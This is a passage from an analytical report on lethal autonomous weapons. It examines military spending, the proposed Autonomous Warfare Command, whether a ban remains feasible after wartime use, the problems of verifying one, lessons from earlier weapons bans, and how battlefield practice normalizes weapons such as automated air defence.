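A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. Part of the 242-fold increase may therefore come from moving work that others used to fund into one office's budget.

The same problem arises in Ukraine, where the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that the government began buying in 2024 were a tiny share of the country's drone production. Comparable budget figures for other countries are too scarce to rank them reliably by spending on autonomous weapons. The British government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2025 defence review, but this total too includes many kinds of uncrewed systems. Russia's spending is visible mainly in the weapons its forces use, and China does not publish a detailed defence budget. Exports are a better guide to the size of the industry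 in Turkey and Israel than any autonomy budget.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Replicator had no permanent home, but its successors may get one. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027.

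A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress. Owen West and Max Strasiser write in their memo that, without legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress may well agree, since the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defense policy bill would permit a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems.

The individual services are also reorganizing. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that a memo of 1 October created an Army command for "futures and autonomous systems". Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the new joint command.

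The command's approved mission, despite its name, is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities", and most of these could have human operators. The command matters for arms control because it is permanent. The November memo also called for new career fields in robotics, so officers would soon have promotions, budgets and training courses that depend on these weapons.

### How spending could change a negotiating position

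Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, urges Congress in a paper to require human involvement in lethal attacks. "Programs in procurement acquire constituencies", the group argues, and armed forces come to depend on the weapons they field and adapt their doctrine to them. The paper is about domestic law, but the same pressures could affect the instructions a government gives its diplomats.

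Stockpiles are the simplest interest that military spending creates, because a government that has bought 10,000 weapons loses their value if it signs a treaty forbidding their use. With autonomous weapons, the loss may be small. A drone that can either choose its own target or let a pilot choose would still be usable if a ban removed the first mode. The loss is greatest where jamming cuts off the pilot, but even there terminal guidance would remain legal under most proposals. Cheap drones also go out of date quickly. The Pentagon intended to replace Replicator's systems much sooner than it replaces ships or aircraft, so a ban phased in over a few years would make few of them worthless.

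Companies and workers have a lasting interest in military spending because they want further orders after each one is filled. They can lobby legislators, who control budgets and often have to approve treaties. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so just over a third can defeat it.

The Pentagon promotes its budget partly by saying that its $756.8 billion for weapons, equipment and research of all kinds will create hundreds of thousands of jobs. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), DAWG's director told senators that the office gives industry a clear "demand signal".

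Replicator shows that such a constituency does not form automatically. The Pentagon's second-highest official launched it publicly and it had suppliers, yet the department dissolved it within about two and a half years. One-time funding may also create weaker interests than annual budgets, because a company will hesitate to build a factory for a single year's orders. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues similarly for regular funding, and adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. If that reasoning is right, $3 billion a year in the regular budget could matter more to future treaty talks than a single payment of $53.6 billion.

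Military doctrine can create a stronger interest than either stocks or jobs. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that Ukrainian frontline units often have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised soldiers. In some places no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front, and drones, ground robots, mines and artillery do much of the work that infantry used to do. To give up drones, a government in this position would have to find tens of thousands of soldiers. Most of its drones still have pilots, so a ban on autonomous weapons would weaken its defences much less today. The ban would weaken them more if jamming made piloted drones useless and commanders planned their defences around machines that choose targets.

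Governments may also fear that a rival will sign a ban and then cheat. Marks told senators that adversaries were "investing heavily" and cited Rubicon, a Russian unit that buys drones, trains operators and develops tactics outside the normal military structure. Autonomous weapons make this fear especially hard to relieve, because an inspector may be unable to tell whether a crew will use a weapon in its autonomous mode.

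An example with invented numbers shows how these interests combine. Suppose a government would gain 1 if both it and its rival obeyed a ban, and lose 4 if it obeyed while the rival cheated. If *p* is the chance of cheating, the expected gain from joining is (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 20 percent. If lost orders and unusable stocks reduce the gain from a ban to 0.5, the government will join only if *p* is below about 11 percent. The rival's own spending may also make cheating look more likely.

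A rival's military spending may also make a government more interested in a treaty banning autonomous weapons, because one that expects to lose an arms race has more to gain from mutual restraint.

### Positions before and after the money

If spending changed negotiating positions, governments should have become more opposed to binding rules after they invested. The United States fits this pattern poorly. It was already defending a deliberately open standard of human judgment in 2016, seven years before Replicator. It voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, after Replicator began, and against the 2025 resolution.

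That change came after the large autonomy request for 2026, but also after a change of president, and the new administration was loosening limits on military AI more generally. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The change of government is at least as good an explanation for the vote as the budget request.

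Britain opposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before it declared any investment in them. In 2015 the Foreign Office told The Guardian that a ban was unnecessary because existing law was sufficient, and that Britain was not developing such weapons. British officials may have wanted to keep the option open or to stay close to the United States, but they had no acknowledged stock of the weapons to protect.

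Russia took a similar position early. In a November 2017 working paper for the expert group, it complained that the discussion lacked working examples of the weapons. Its forces began using image recognition on the Lancet-3 about six years later. The spending that outsiders can see came after Russia took this position, so it cannot have been the cause. But Russia may have had secret programmes in 2017, so investment may still have played a part.

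Israeli industry had developed the Harpy long before the talks began, so Israel's position on a treaty cannot be compared before and after that investment. Its resistance to a treaty is consistent with the idea that military spending creates interests opposed to one, but also with a general distrust of UN arms control.

In April 2018 China's delegation told the expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It had defined these weapons narrowly, as those that nobody could stop after launch and that could learn and expand their own abilities. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban while continuing to invest in almost everything its military might use.

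Pakistan is the clearest exception to the idea that military investment leads states to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. It called for a ban at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 and has continued to support one, even after first using its own armed drone in combat in 2015. Its drones were remotely piloted, so a ban would have affected them little. India, its rival, has bought Israeli Harops and voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution. Pakistan may see a ban as a way to limit a richer competitor that can outspend it.

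These cases are too few to measure how much spending matters, and governments rarely explain the real reasons for their instructions to diplomats. But the cases do suggest that many positions predate the recent surge in spending. The interests that spending creates may better explain why governments find it hard to abandon their opposition to a ban than why they first opposed one.

### Investors who want rules

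Governments that invest in autonomy can still favour international rules. In 2022 Germany, France and several other European states proposed a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and restrict other autonomous weapons. In November 2024 Germany's defence minister confirmed that Ukraine would receive 4,000 AI-guided attack drones from the German company Helsing. Helsing says that people keep control of the critical decisions, in which case the proposed prohibition would not cover its drones.

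Liang reports that the US Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and also wrote rules for them into its 2027 defence policy bill. The rules would require that human operators can supervise and stop the systems, and that the military keeps records of how the software selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The text came largely from Democrats, and Republicans accepted it, but the House version leaves more to the Pentagon and it is uncertain whether Congress will pass the Senate's rules.

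Those who invest in autonomous weapons can have good reasons to want limits on them. A commander does not want a drone that attacks friendly troops, and a manufacturer may prefer one clear standard to several conflicting ones. Rules can also make it easier to win public support for buying the weapons.

But neither the European proposal nor the Senate bill would require its supporters to give up a weapon they are known to rely on. Spending may therefore influence which limits governments want more than whether they want any. Germany's position would be a harder test of this if its army came to depend on drones that choose their own targets and its diplomats still supported a treaty banning them.

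## Whether deployment made a ban less feasible

The use of autonomous weapons in war has made a ban harder to achieve, but how much harder depends on what the ban would cover. A ban on all autonomous weapons was already unrealistic when the talks began, because navies relied on guns that automatically fire at incoming missiles. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people was more feasible then, but its prospects have since declined more. Prospects have declined least for the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, although Russia and the United States still resist making it binding.

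### Four conditions for a workable ban

A ban is feasible only if governments can define what they are banning, the states that matter join, someone can check whether members comply, and members obey the ban during war.

A treaty can meet some of these conditions but not others. Anti-personnel mines are easy to define, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty that bans them. All three joined the chemical weapons treaty, which has professional inspectors, yet Syria used chlorine as a weapon after joining.

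Which states a treaty needs depends on its purpose. A treaty could keep autonomous weapons out of the war in Ukraine only if both Russia and Ukraine obeyed it. A treaty meant to keep them away from police forces and armed groups would depend more on countries that export drones, such as Turkey, Israel and China.

### Three proposals

A total ban would outlaw every autonomous weapon, including the radar-hunting Harpy and a warship's gun in automatic mode. Even the ICRC, a leading advocate of new rules, does not want this. It says in an advocacy paper that it wants to prevent the use of "the most unacceptable" autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026).

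A ban on weapons that target people would be narrower. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. A drone that searched for tanks would stay legal, even though tanks have crews. A drone that searched for rifles would probably be illegal, since it would in effect be searching for the people carrying them. The rule is less clear for a drone that searched for motorcycles, which Russian assault troops often ride.

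The ICRC fears that such weapons would spread beyond war. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, and a machine triggered by a person's presence could hardly meet that standard. Armed groups might also acquire the weapons or modify them for terrorism.

Under the two-tier approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee and limit, and would restrict all others. The ICRC also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but governments could adopt two tiers without that ban. The expert group's July 2026 draft included the two tiers but left out the ban.

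The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a military target if it is carrying soldiers, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a drone finds it. A tank would still be a military target. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

### The definition of September 2026

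On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report that defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other technology "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target without an operator stepping in, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life". Aurel Sari of the University of Exeter analyses the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

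Russia and the United States both accepted this wording, so governments came closer to a shared definition while the weapons spread. In this respect a ban is more feasible than it was in 2014.

Because the definition uses the word "capable", it covers a drone with an autonomous mode even if its crew always chooses the targets. An inspector therefore would not need to know which mode the crew had used. But a ban based on capability would also cover many drones that armies regard as piloted, so armies would resist it more than a ban based on use.

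Sari is more concerned about networks. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. This would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final version requires only that the parts operate together. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, and thinks states might now have to treat ordinary sensors as parts of a weapon and review their legality.

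The phrase about loss of life is also new and does not appear in an earlier version by the chair, which Sari (2026) quotes in a working paper. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that had insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Read literally, the definition may exclude a drone that destroys an unoccupied radar, or a ship's gun that only shoots down missiles. Excluding the gun would remove one of the oldest objections to a ban, but the gun would probably be included if it could also fire at crewed aircraft.

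States agreed less about what to do with the weapons. The July draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. It also required the weapons to be predictable and their workings traceable. The United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions, two diplomatic sources told the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin. A week after the report's adoption, Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had changed the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. At the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair called the result monumental.

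Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, said it could join the consensus because the text created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. Other governments may have accepted the text's definition for the same reason, and it will be harder to agree on once a prohibition depends on it.

### The argument that it is too late

Gerald Mako makes a version of this argument in Small Wars Journal, writing that once autonomous strikes prove effective in combat, "reversing course becomes extremely difficult". Mako does not think all rules are pointless. He wants the United States to promote standards for testing and accountability instead of a total ban, which adversaries might ignore. In its full form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

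1. Use in war has proved that autonomous weapons are valuable, so armed forces will not give them up.
2. The technology has spread to too many makers for anyone to contain it.
3. The same drone can be autonomous or not depending on its software, so nobody can check compliance.
4. A ban is therefore unattainable.

### Military value

The wars have shown that cheap drones are valuable and that terminal guidance makes them more so, but there is much less evidence for the value of drones that choose their own targets. The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar achieved little, even by the developer's account, and the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia missed its apparent target.

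In June 2025, Ukraine successfully attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones in Operation Spiderweb. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* highlights the drones' terminal guidance, which let them finish a strike if jamming cut them off from their operators. But people had chosen the targets, so even a total ban on autonomous weapons would have allowed the attack.

Under a ban, an army would therefore lose only the extra hits it could get by letting drones choose targets. The number of extra hits depends heavily on jamming. Suppose an army flies 1,000 drones. If the pilot finds a target before losing the link, terminal guidance hits it 75 percent of the time. If the pilot loses the link earlier, a drone that can choose its own target finds and hits a suitable target half the time, and a drone that can't is wasted.

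| | Link lost early on 300 flights | Link lost early on 800 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on targets a pilot chose | 525 | 150 |
| Extra hits if drones may choose targets | 150 | 400 |
| Share of all hits that a ban would cost | 22% | 73% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a military could tolerate a ban in one year and lose a lot from the same ban in another. Fibre-optic drones reduce that loss, while better jammers and a shortage of pilots increase it.

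The premise therefore overstates what the wars have proved so far. But armies buy weapons for future wars, and both Russia and Ukraine have reason to expect heavier jamming. A government that thinks it may soon need drones that choose their own targets will hesitate to renounce them, even if early versions performed badly.

### The number of makers

Many countries now produce loitering munitions, and some Russian guidance systems run on cheap hobbyist computers. This rules out an agreement in which a few suppliers withhold an essential part. Such an agreement might have been possible when only a handful of companies could make a weapon like the Harpy, but only if their governments had wanted it.

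A ban can also prohibit armies from using a weapon and companies from selling it to them, even if ordinary electronics shops sell the parts. Anti-personnel mines are simpler than any drone, and people can make them at home, but most of the about 50 countries that once produced them have stopped.

The spread of the technology may also give more governments a reason to want rules. A state with no enemies nearby may still worry about criminals or insurgents with drones that hunt people. A treaty could stop its members from selling finished weapons that might later reach such groups, although it would not bind the groups themselves.

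### Checking what the software does

Deployment has damaged verification more clearly than any other condition for a feasible ban. Verification was already difficult because Harpys with a data link could work with or without an operator choosing the target. Inspectors could have counted Harpys, but they could not count all the drones in Ukraine, and a crew can change what each drone does by loading new software.

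An inspector could most easily check whether a drone has the camera and computer it needs to choose targets, but many piloted drones have them too, so the inspector would also have to find out whether the software can attack without approval. If the treaty limited use and not just design, someone would have to show that a crew had used that function in a particular attack.

A large number of drones would not make inspection much harder, because inspectors could test a random sample. If 1 percent of an army's drones contained forbidden software, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, whether the army owned 10,000 drones or 2 million. It would be harder to stop the army from removing the software before the inspection and reinstalling it the next day. Mako similarly argues that military bureaucracies set rules for equipment when they buy it and are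 not prepared for an update a week later that changes what it can do.

Attacks may leave few traces. As Mako notes, a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. A loitering munition also destroys much of its own hardware. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were fortunate that the computer survived and its code was readable.

A ban on weapons that target people would also be hard to verify, because software must recognise people both to attack them and to avoid them. An inspector who found a category called "person" in a drone's code would still have to work out what the drone does when it detects a person. The inspector could do this with the full code and time to test it, but few armies would allow either.

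Engineers could make cheating harder, for example by locking a drone's warhead until the operator's controller sends a coded approval for one particular target. The operator could send the code when locking on, before jamming cuts the link, so the rule would still allow terminal guidance. The controller would store a record of each approval, which would survive the drone's destruction. After a suspicious attack, the army would have to show the record to an inspector, and a missing record would count against it. But frontline workshops routinely modify drones and could remove the lock, and an army at war would be reluctant to reveal its records.

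Much of the useful evidence would come from prisoners, former crew members and documents. Manufacturers advertise what their weapons can do, as STM did in 2018, and armies write training manuals and purchase orders. Such evidence is more likely to expose a large programme, which needs factories and training courses, than an occasional violation by one unit.

A ban can also exist without good verification. The mine treaty relies mainly on members' own reports, and the protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections. Under the mine treaty, a directional mine of the Claymore type is legal if a soldier sets it off by remote control but illegal if it explodes when someone touches a tripwire, and the difference is a cheap, removable part. Governments accepted weak verification because the rule was worth having anyway. They may be less willing to accept it for autonomous weapons, because a rival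 that cheated might gain more.

### Which states would join

In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to an opinion article in Asia Times. The article answers the claim of inevitability by arguing that binding rules are inevitable because they are necessary. That prediction is no more reliable, since states often fail to agree on things they need. But the vote shows that deployment has not destroyed support for rules.

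Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that negotiating has "never been more feasible", because of this support and because a text exists. It also says that 65 or more parties could get around the consensus rule for starting talks by calling a negotiating conference open to all states.

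The main military powers have been less willing to accept new rules. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to control these weapons. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. At the review conference in November 2026, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

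Russia was already resisting new rules in 2017, so deployment did not create its opposition. Deployment may have hardened that opposition, but the conference is not evidence that it did, because Russia would probably have objected anyway.

Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* that states could agree on rules outside the Convention, and that these would have value even if China, Russia and the United States stayed away. States negotiated the mine treaty this way after talks under the Convention had produced only restrictions. An autonomous weapons treaty of this kind could affect what its members buy, export and bring to joint operations with allies. It would do little for Ukrainians unless Russia changed its behaviour, and Ukraine would be unlikely to join while Russia stayed out.

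### Nasu's argument about costs and benefits

Hitoshi Nasu gave a more general reason for doubt in the 2021 Lieber Institute article on the Kargu-2. He argued that a weapons treaty works only if states share a political interest in it and the costs of developing and using the weapon outweigh its military benefit. He wrote that these conditions are especially hard to meet while nobody knows a technology's full potential, and he expected rules based on fear of the unknown to be short-lived.

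Nasu also thinks a comprehensive ban is unnecessary. Existing law prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a commander can reduce the risk to civilians by using autonomous drones only where few or none are likely to be. He asks why such a drone would be less humane than long-range artillery, which may kill more bystanders.

The argument that states won't give up useful weapons is persuasive against a total ban. No navy will give up a gun that stops missiles, and the gun seldom endangers civilians. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) explains that people can control such systems fairly well because the user is close by and can switch the system off, and because the targets are simple, fixed types such as incoming munitions.

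The argument that deployment made a ban less feasible is less persuasive for narrower rules, because each rule takes away a different benefit. An army that could not use drones to hunt people autonomously could still use them against tanks, and its human pilots could still attack soldiers. The drawbacks of each use also differ. A drone that hunts people may kill its own side's troops, and soldiers who know that it cannot recognise surrender have less reason to stop fighting.

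States can also use a treaty to add to a weapon's disadvantages, by making it harder to export, exposing officers to prosecution and complicating operations with allies who have banned it. Nasu's condition is therefore partly a result of successful treaties as well as a requirement for them. But these disadvantages matter little to a government that expects to lose a war without the weapon.

Uncertainty about a technology's potential can also help a treaty. Before a weapon is in service, no officer has built a career on it and no company depends on its sales, so governments may find it easier to give up. But Nasu is right that they may also refuse to renounce a weapon that could prove decisive. The history of weapons bans includes examples of both.

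### What earlier bans show

States banned blinding lasers in 1995, in a protocol to the same Convention. Several countries had developed such weapons, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, but no army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon. Supporters of an early ban on autonomous weapons often cite this case, but armies gave up very little, because they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and kept the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding bombs. It is therefore unclear whether the ban succeeded because it was early or because the weapon had little military value.

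Poison gas shows that an early ban can fail. In 1899, before modern gas warfare, European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, a method the wording did not mention, and Britain also used gas within months.

After the war, states tried again with a 1925 protocol that banned the use of chemical weapons, though many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks but did not use them against one another on the battlefield, largely because they feared retaliation and because gas masks had made gas less useful. A full ban on possession followed in 1993, 78 years after Ypres, and by 2023 the members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Heavy use did not make a ban impossible, but Iraq and Syria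 both used chemical weapons despite the rules.

Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades when most states banned them in 1997. Mines still had military value, since they slow an attacker and free soldiers for other tasks, but they were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, often long after the fighting ended. More than 160 states joined the ban, and members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines.

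That ban came under pressure when Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a huge scale. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Ukraine, also a member, said it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends.

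| Rule | Use before the rule | Main military powers | Fate in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | Almost none | Most joined, but not the United States | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Use of chemical weapons, 1925 | Very heavy | Joined, the United States only in 1975 | Mostly held in Europe in the Second World War; later violations elsewhere |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No wide use | Joined | No severe test so far |
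| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Very heavy | United States, Russia and China stayed out | Five members bordering Russia gave notice in 2025 |

Timing alone does not explain these results, since one early ban held, another collapsed, and both late bans achieved a great deal. A ban's success seems to depend more on how useful the weapon is to a country in danger and whether that country's enemy obeys the same rule. The five states that left the mine treaty faced a neighbour that had never joined it, and Nasu's argument fits their decision well. They would face the same neighbour under a treaty on autonomous weapons. But most members of the mine treaty stayed, so the withdrawals show where such a rule is weakest, not that it was useless.

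### How much deployment damaged each proposal

Deployment did most damage to the proposal that had the most to lose.

| Proposal | Prospects when the talks began | Main effect of deployment | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | Moderate: few such weapons apart from mines, which most states had already banned | Armies and companies now have drones that can recognise people | Greatest |
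| Total ban | Very poor: existing air defences already ruled it out | More weapons to give up and more software to check | Moderate |
| Two-tier approach | Moderate, but only as a long-term aim | Harder to verify, but compatible with most weapons in use | Least |

When the talks began, armies would have given up little by accepting a ban on weapons that target people, as with the ban on blinding lasers. That is changing because Turkish and Ukrainian companies now make drone software that can recognise people. Even so, no government openly relies on drones that find and attack people without human approval, so this ban remains more realistic than one on all autonomous weapons. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that observers at the talks asked for a ban on weapons that target people at a consultation in January 2026. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death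 decisions* (2026) repeated the call in December, less than two weeks after the review conference.

Deployment reduced the chances of a total ban less, because they were so low to begin with. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes defensive systems as the most common weapons with autonomous functions. Drones added to the weapons that armies would have to give up, but a treaty that also outlawed missile defences would have failed even without the drones.

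Deployment reduced the feasibility of the two-tier approach least, because that approach would leave most of the drones in Ukraine legal, including all those that only follow a target a pilot has chosen. The wars have also shown which restrictions matter, such as rules on what a drone must do when jamming throws it off course. But deployment threatens individual restrictions more than the approach as a whole. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature would prevent armies from sending drones to search by themselves for civilian lorries or fuel tanks that might be supplying the enemy. Russia may already have used a drone in this way in Zaporizhzhia, and other armies attacking an enemy's supply lines will want to do the same.

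## How battlefield practice can make a weapon normal

A ban is easier to negotiate while governments still regard the weapon as wrong. Armed forces can change that view by using the weapon until it seems ordinary and acceptable. Scholars call this normalization. Human supervision of air defence systems shrank this way over decades, without any public decision. There is much less evidence that drones that choose people to attack have become normal. Governments deny using them or say nothing, and 163 states backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026.

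### How campaigners spread a norm

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour, whether or not it is written into law. The best-known account of how norms spread, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), divides a norm's life into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, activists whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Campaigners against landmines, for example, presented mines as a humanitarian problem instead of a military one. If enough states agree, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this seldom happened before about a third of all states had adopted the norm. It also mattered which states adopted it, since a norm can fail without the countries whose behaviour most needs to change.

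After the tipping point, other governments join quickly in a cascade, often because they want to look respectable abroad. About 60 states supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed one that December. In the last stage, internalization, people follow the norm out of habit and stop arguing about it, as most people have with women's right to vote.

Many norms never get that far. Alan Bloomfield argued in *Norm Antipreneurs and Theorising Resistance to Normative Change* (2016) that scholars had neglected the people who resist new norms. A norm antipreneur defends the existing order against those promoting a new norm, and usually has the easier job because campaigners must persuade many governments to change, while an antipreneur only has to raise doubts or use a veto. The Convention's consensus rule gives every party a veto, and Russia, which says existing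 law is enough, fits Bloomfield's description well.

But what counts as the existing order is debatable. Russia treats current law as the existing order and a treaty as the change. Campaigners can answer that people have nearly always decided whom to kill in war, and that autonomous weapons are the change. That answer weakens if armies get used to these weapons before a treaty is agreed.

### Norms that nobody debated

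Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, objected that accounts like Finnemore and Sikkink's concentrate on public debate. They argued that norms can also arise from practices, meaning regular ways of doing things. For autonomous weapons, these practices include designing, testing, training and fighting, most of which happen out of public view.

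The other objection is that scholars mainly study fundamental norms, which are about what is morally right, such as human rights. Organisations also have procedural norms, which are about what works. An air force that values quick reactions will regard a faster system as the proper one to use. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bode and Huelss (2017) noted that autonomous weapons do well by such standards because they can improve reaction time, endurance and precision.

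Procedural norms can then alter fundamental ones. If governments agree that humans must keep control of weapons but do not say what control means, engineers still have to decide how many buttons to put on a screen, and instructors have to teach crews when to press them. After twenty years, officers may understand "human control" to mean whatever those crews do, even though the principle itself has not changed.

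Submarine warfare shows how far practice can depart from a written rule. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must normally bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. In the Second World War, Germany and the United States both sank merchant ships without warning. The judges at Nuremberg found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, and it remained in force, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that the US Navy did the same in the Pacific.

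*Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) uses the armed drone as its more recent example. It argues that access to drones seems to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states, although lawyers still dispute when it is legal. This kind of acceptance can influence what officials think they may do, even though it is not customary international law, which requires a general practice that states accept as law.

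The same book contains evidence that using a weapon can also produce disgust instead of acceptance. Governments and the public came to treat chemical and nuclear weapons as especially abhorrent only after armies had used them. The spread of a weapon therefore does not by itself prove that it has become normal.

### What seems normal and what people think is right

Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, separates normality from normativity. A practice is normal when people see it so often that it seems ordinary, and normative when they believe it is just or ought to be done. Many drivers, for instance, go slightly above the speed limit and find this normal without thinking it right.

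A norm can be what people usually do or what they consider appropriate, and Bode worries that the first can lead to the second. People who do something every day tend to find reasons for it, and newcomers learn it as the correct method. Neither sense implies that a practice is good. In an interview for *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode pointed out that slavery was once a norm because many people considered it appropriate.

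### How human control shrank in air defence

Air defence is Bode's main example. Aircraft and missiles became too fast for crews to track and assess by hand, so designers automated detection, then identification and the ranking of threats. Each change solved a practical problem, and no parliament or conference had to decide how much judgment the crew should keep.

In many systems today, the computer identifies a target and recommends an attack, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. Bode told Ruigrok that the supervisor may have as little as ten seconds, which is hardly enough to verify the target independently. The supervisor is still formally in charge, but the job has changed from finding targets to accepting or rejecting the ones the computer identifies.

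Training, like design, can lead operators to rely on a weapon's automatic functions. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing its two crew members, after the system wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

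The task force also recommended giving operators more involvement and control. A serious accident can therefore make an armed force question a practice it had taken for granted. Bode found that people became more willing to talk about how these systems worked after friendly aircraft were shot down, which is one reason air defence is easier to study than most military technology.

Bode then found that participants in the expert group ignored such systems, distanced themselves from them or acknowledged them approvingly, but did not scrutinise the reduced human role. A delegate might, for instance, say that a ship's gun is merely "automated" and so irrelevant to the talks, or cite it as proof that people can supervise autonomous weapons safely. In both cases, the talks would not address the ten seconds an operator has to say yes or no.

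This interpretation is hard to disprove because silence, denial and approval all count as signs that the practice has influenced the talks. Delegates may also have good reasons to accept air defence systems, since the targets are mostly missiles and aircraft and a crew that reacted more slowly might die. People who accept limited supervision there may not accept it when a drone searches a village for soldiers. To establish that the habit has spread, researchers would need to find officers or officials who cite air defence systems to justify such drones.

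### Five signs of normalization

It is easier to test whether a practice has become normal if researchers decide beforehand what would count as evidence. The signs in the table apply to one practice at a time, because an army may consider terminal guidance normal but still find a drone that chooses its own targets unacceptable.

| Sign | Evidence for normalization | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
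| Open admission | A government says its weapons chose their targets and defends this | Governments deny it or insist that a person chose |
| Fading protest | Fewer states and organisations object | Objections continue or increase |
| Softer official language | Governments narrow definitions or replace limits with vague standards | Governments keep or tighten their wording |
| More buyers | Armies order a weapon because it can choose targets | Armies buy it for other reasons and require human approval |
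| Routine legal review | Lawyers approve the practice through ordinary procedures | Approval remains an exception that senior officials must grant |

#### Open admission

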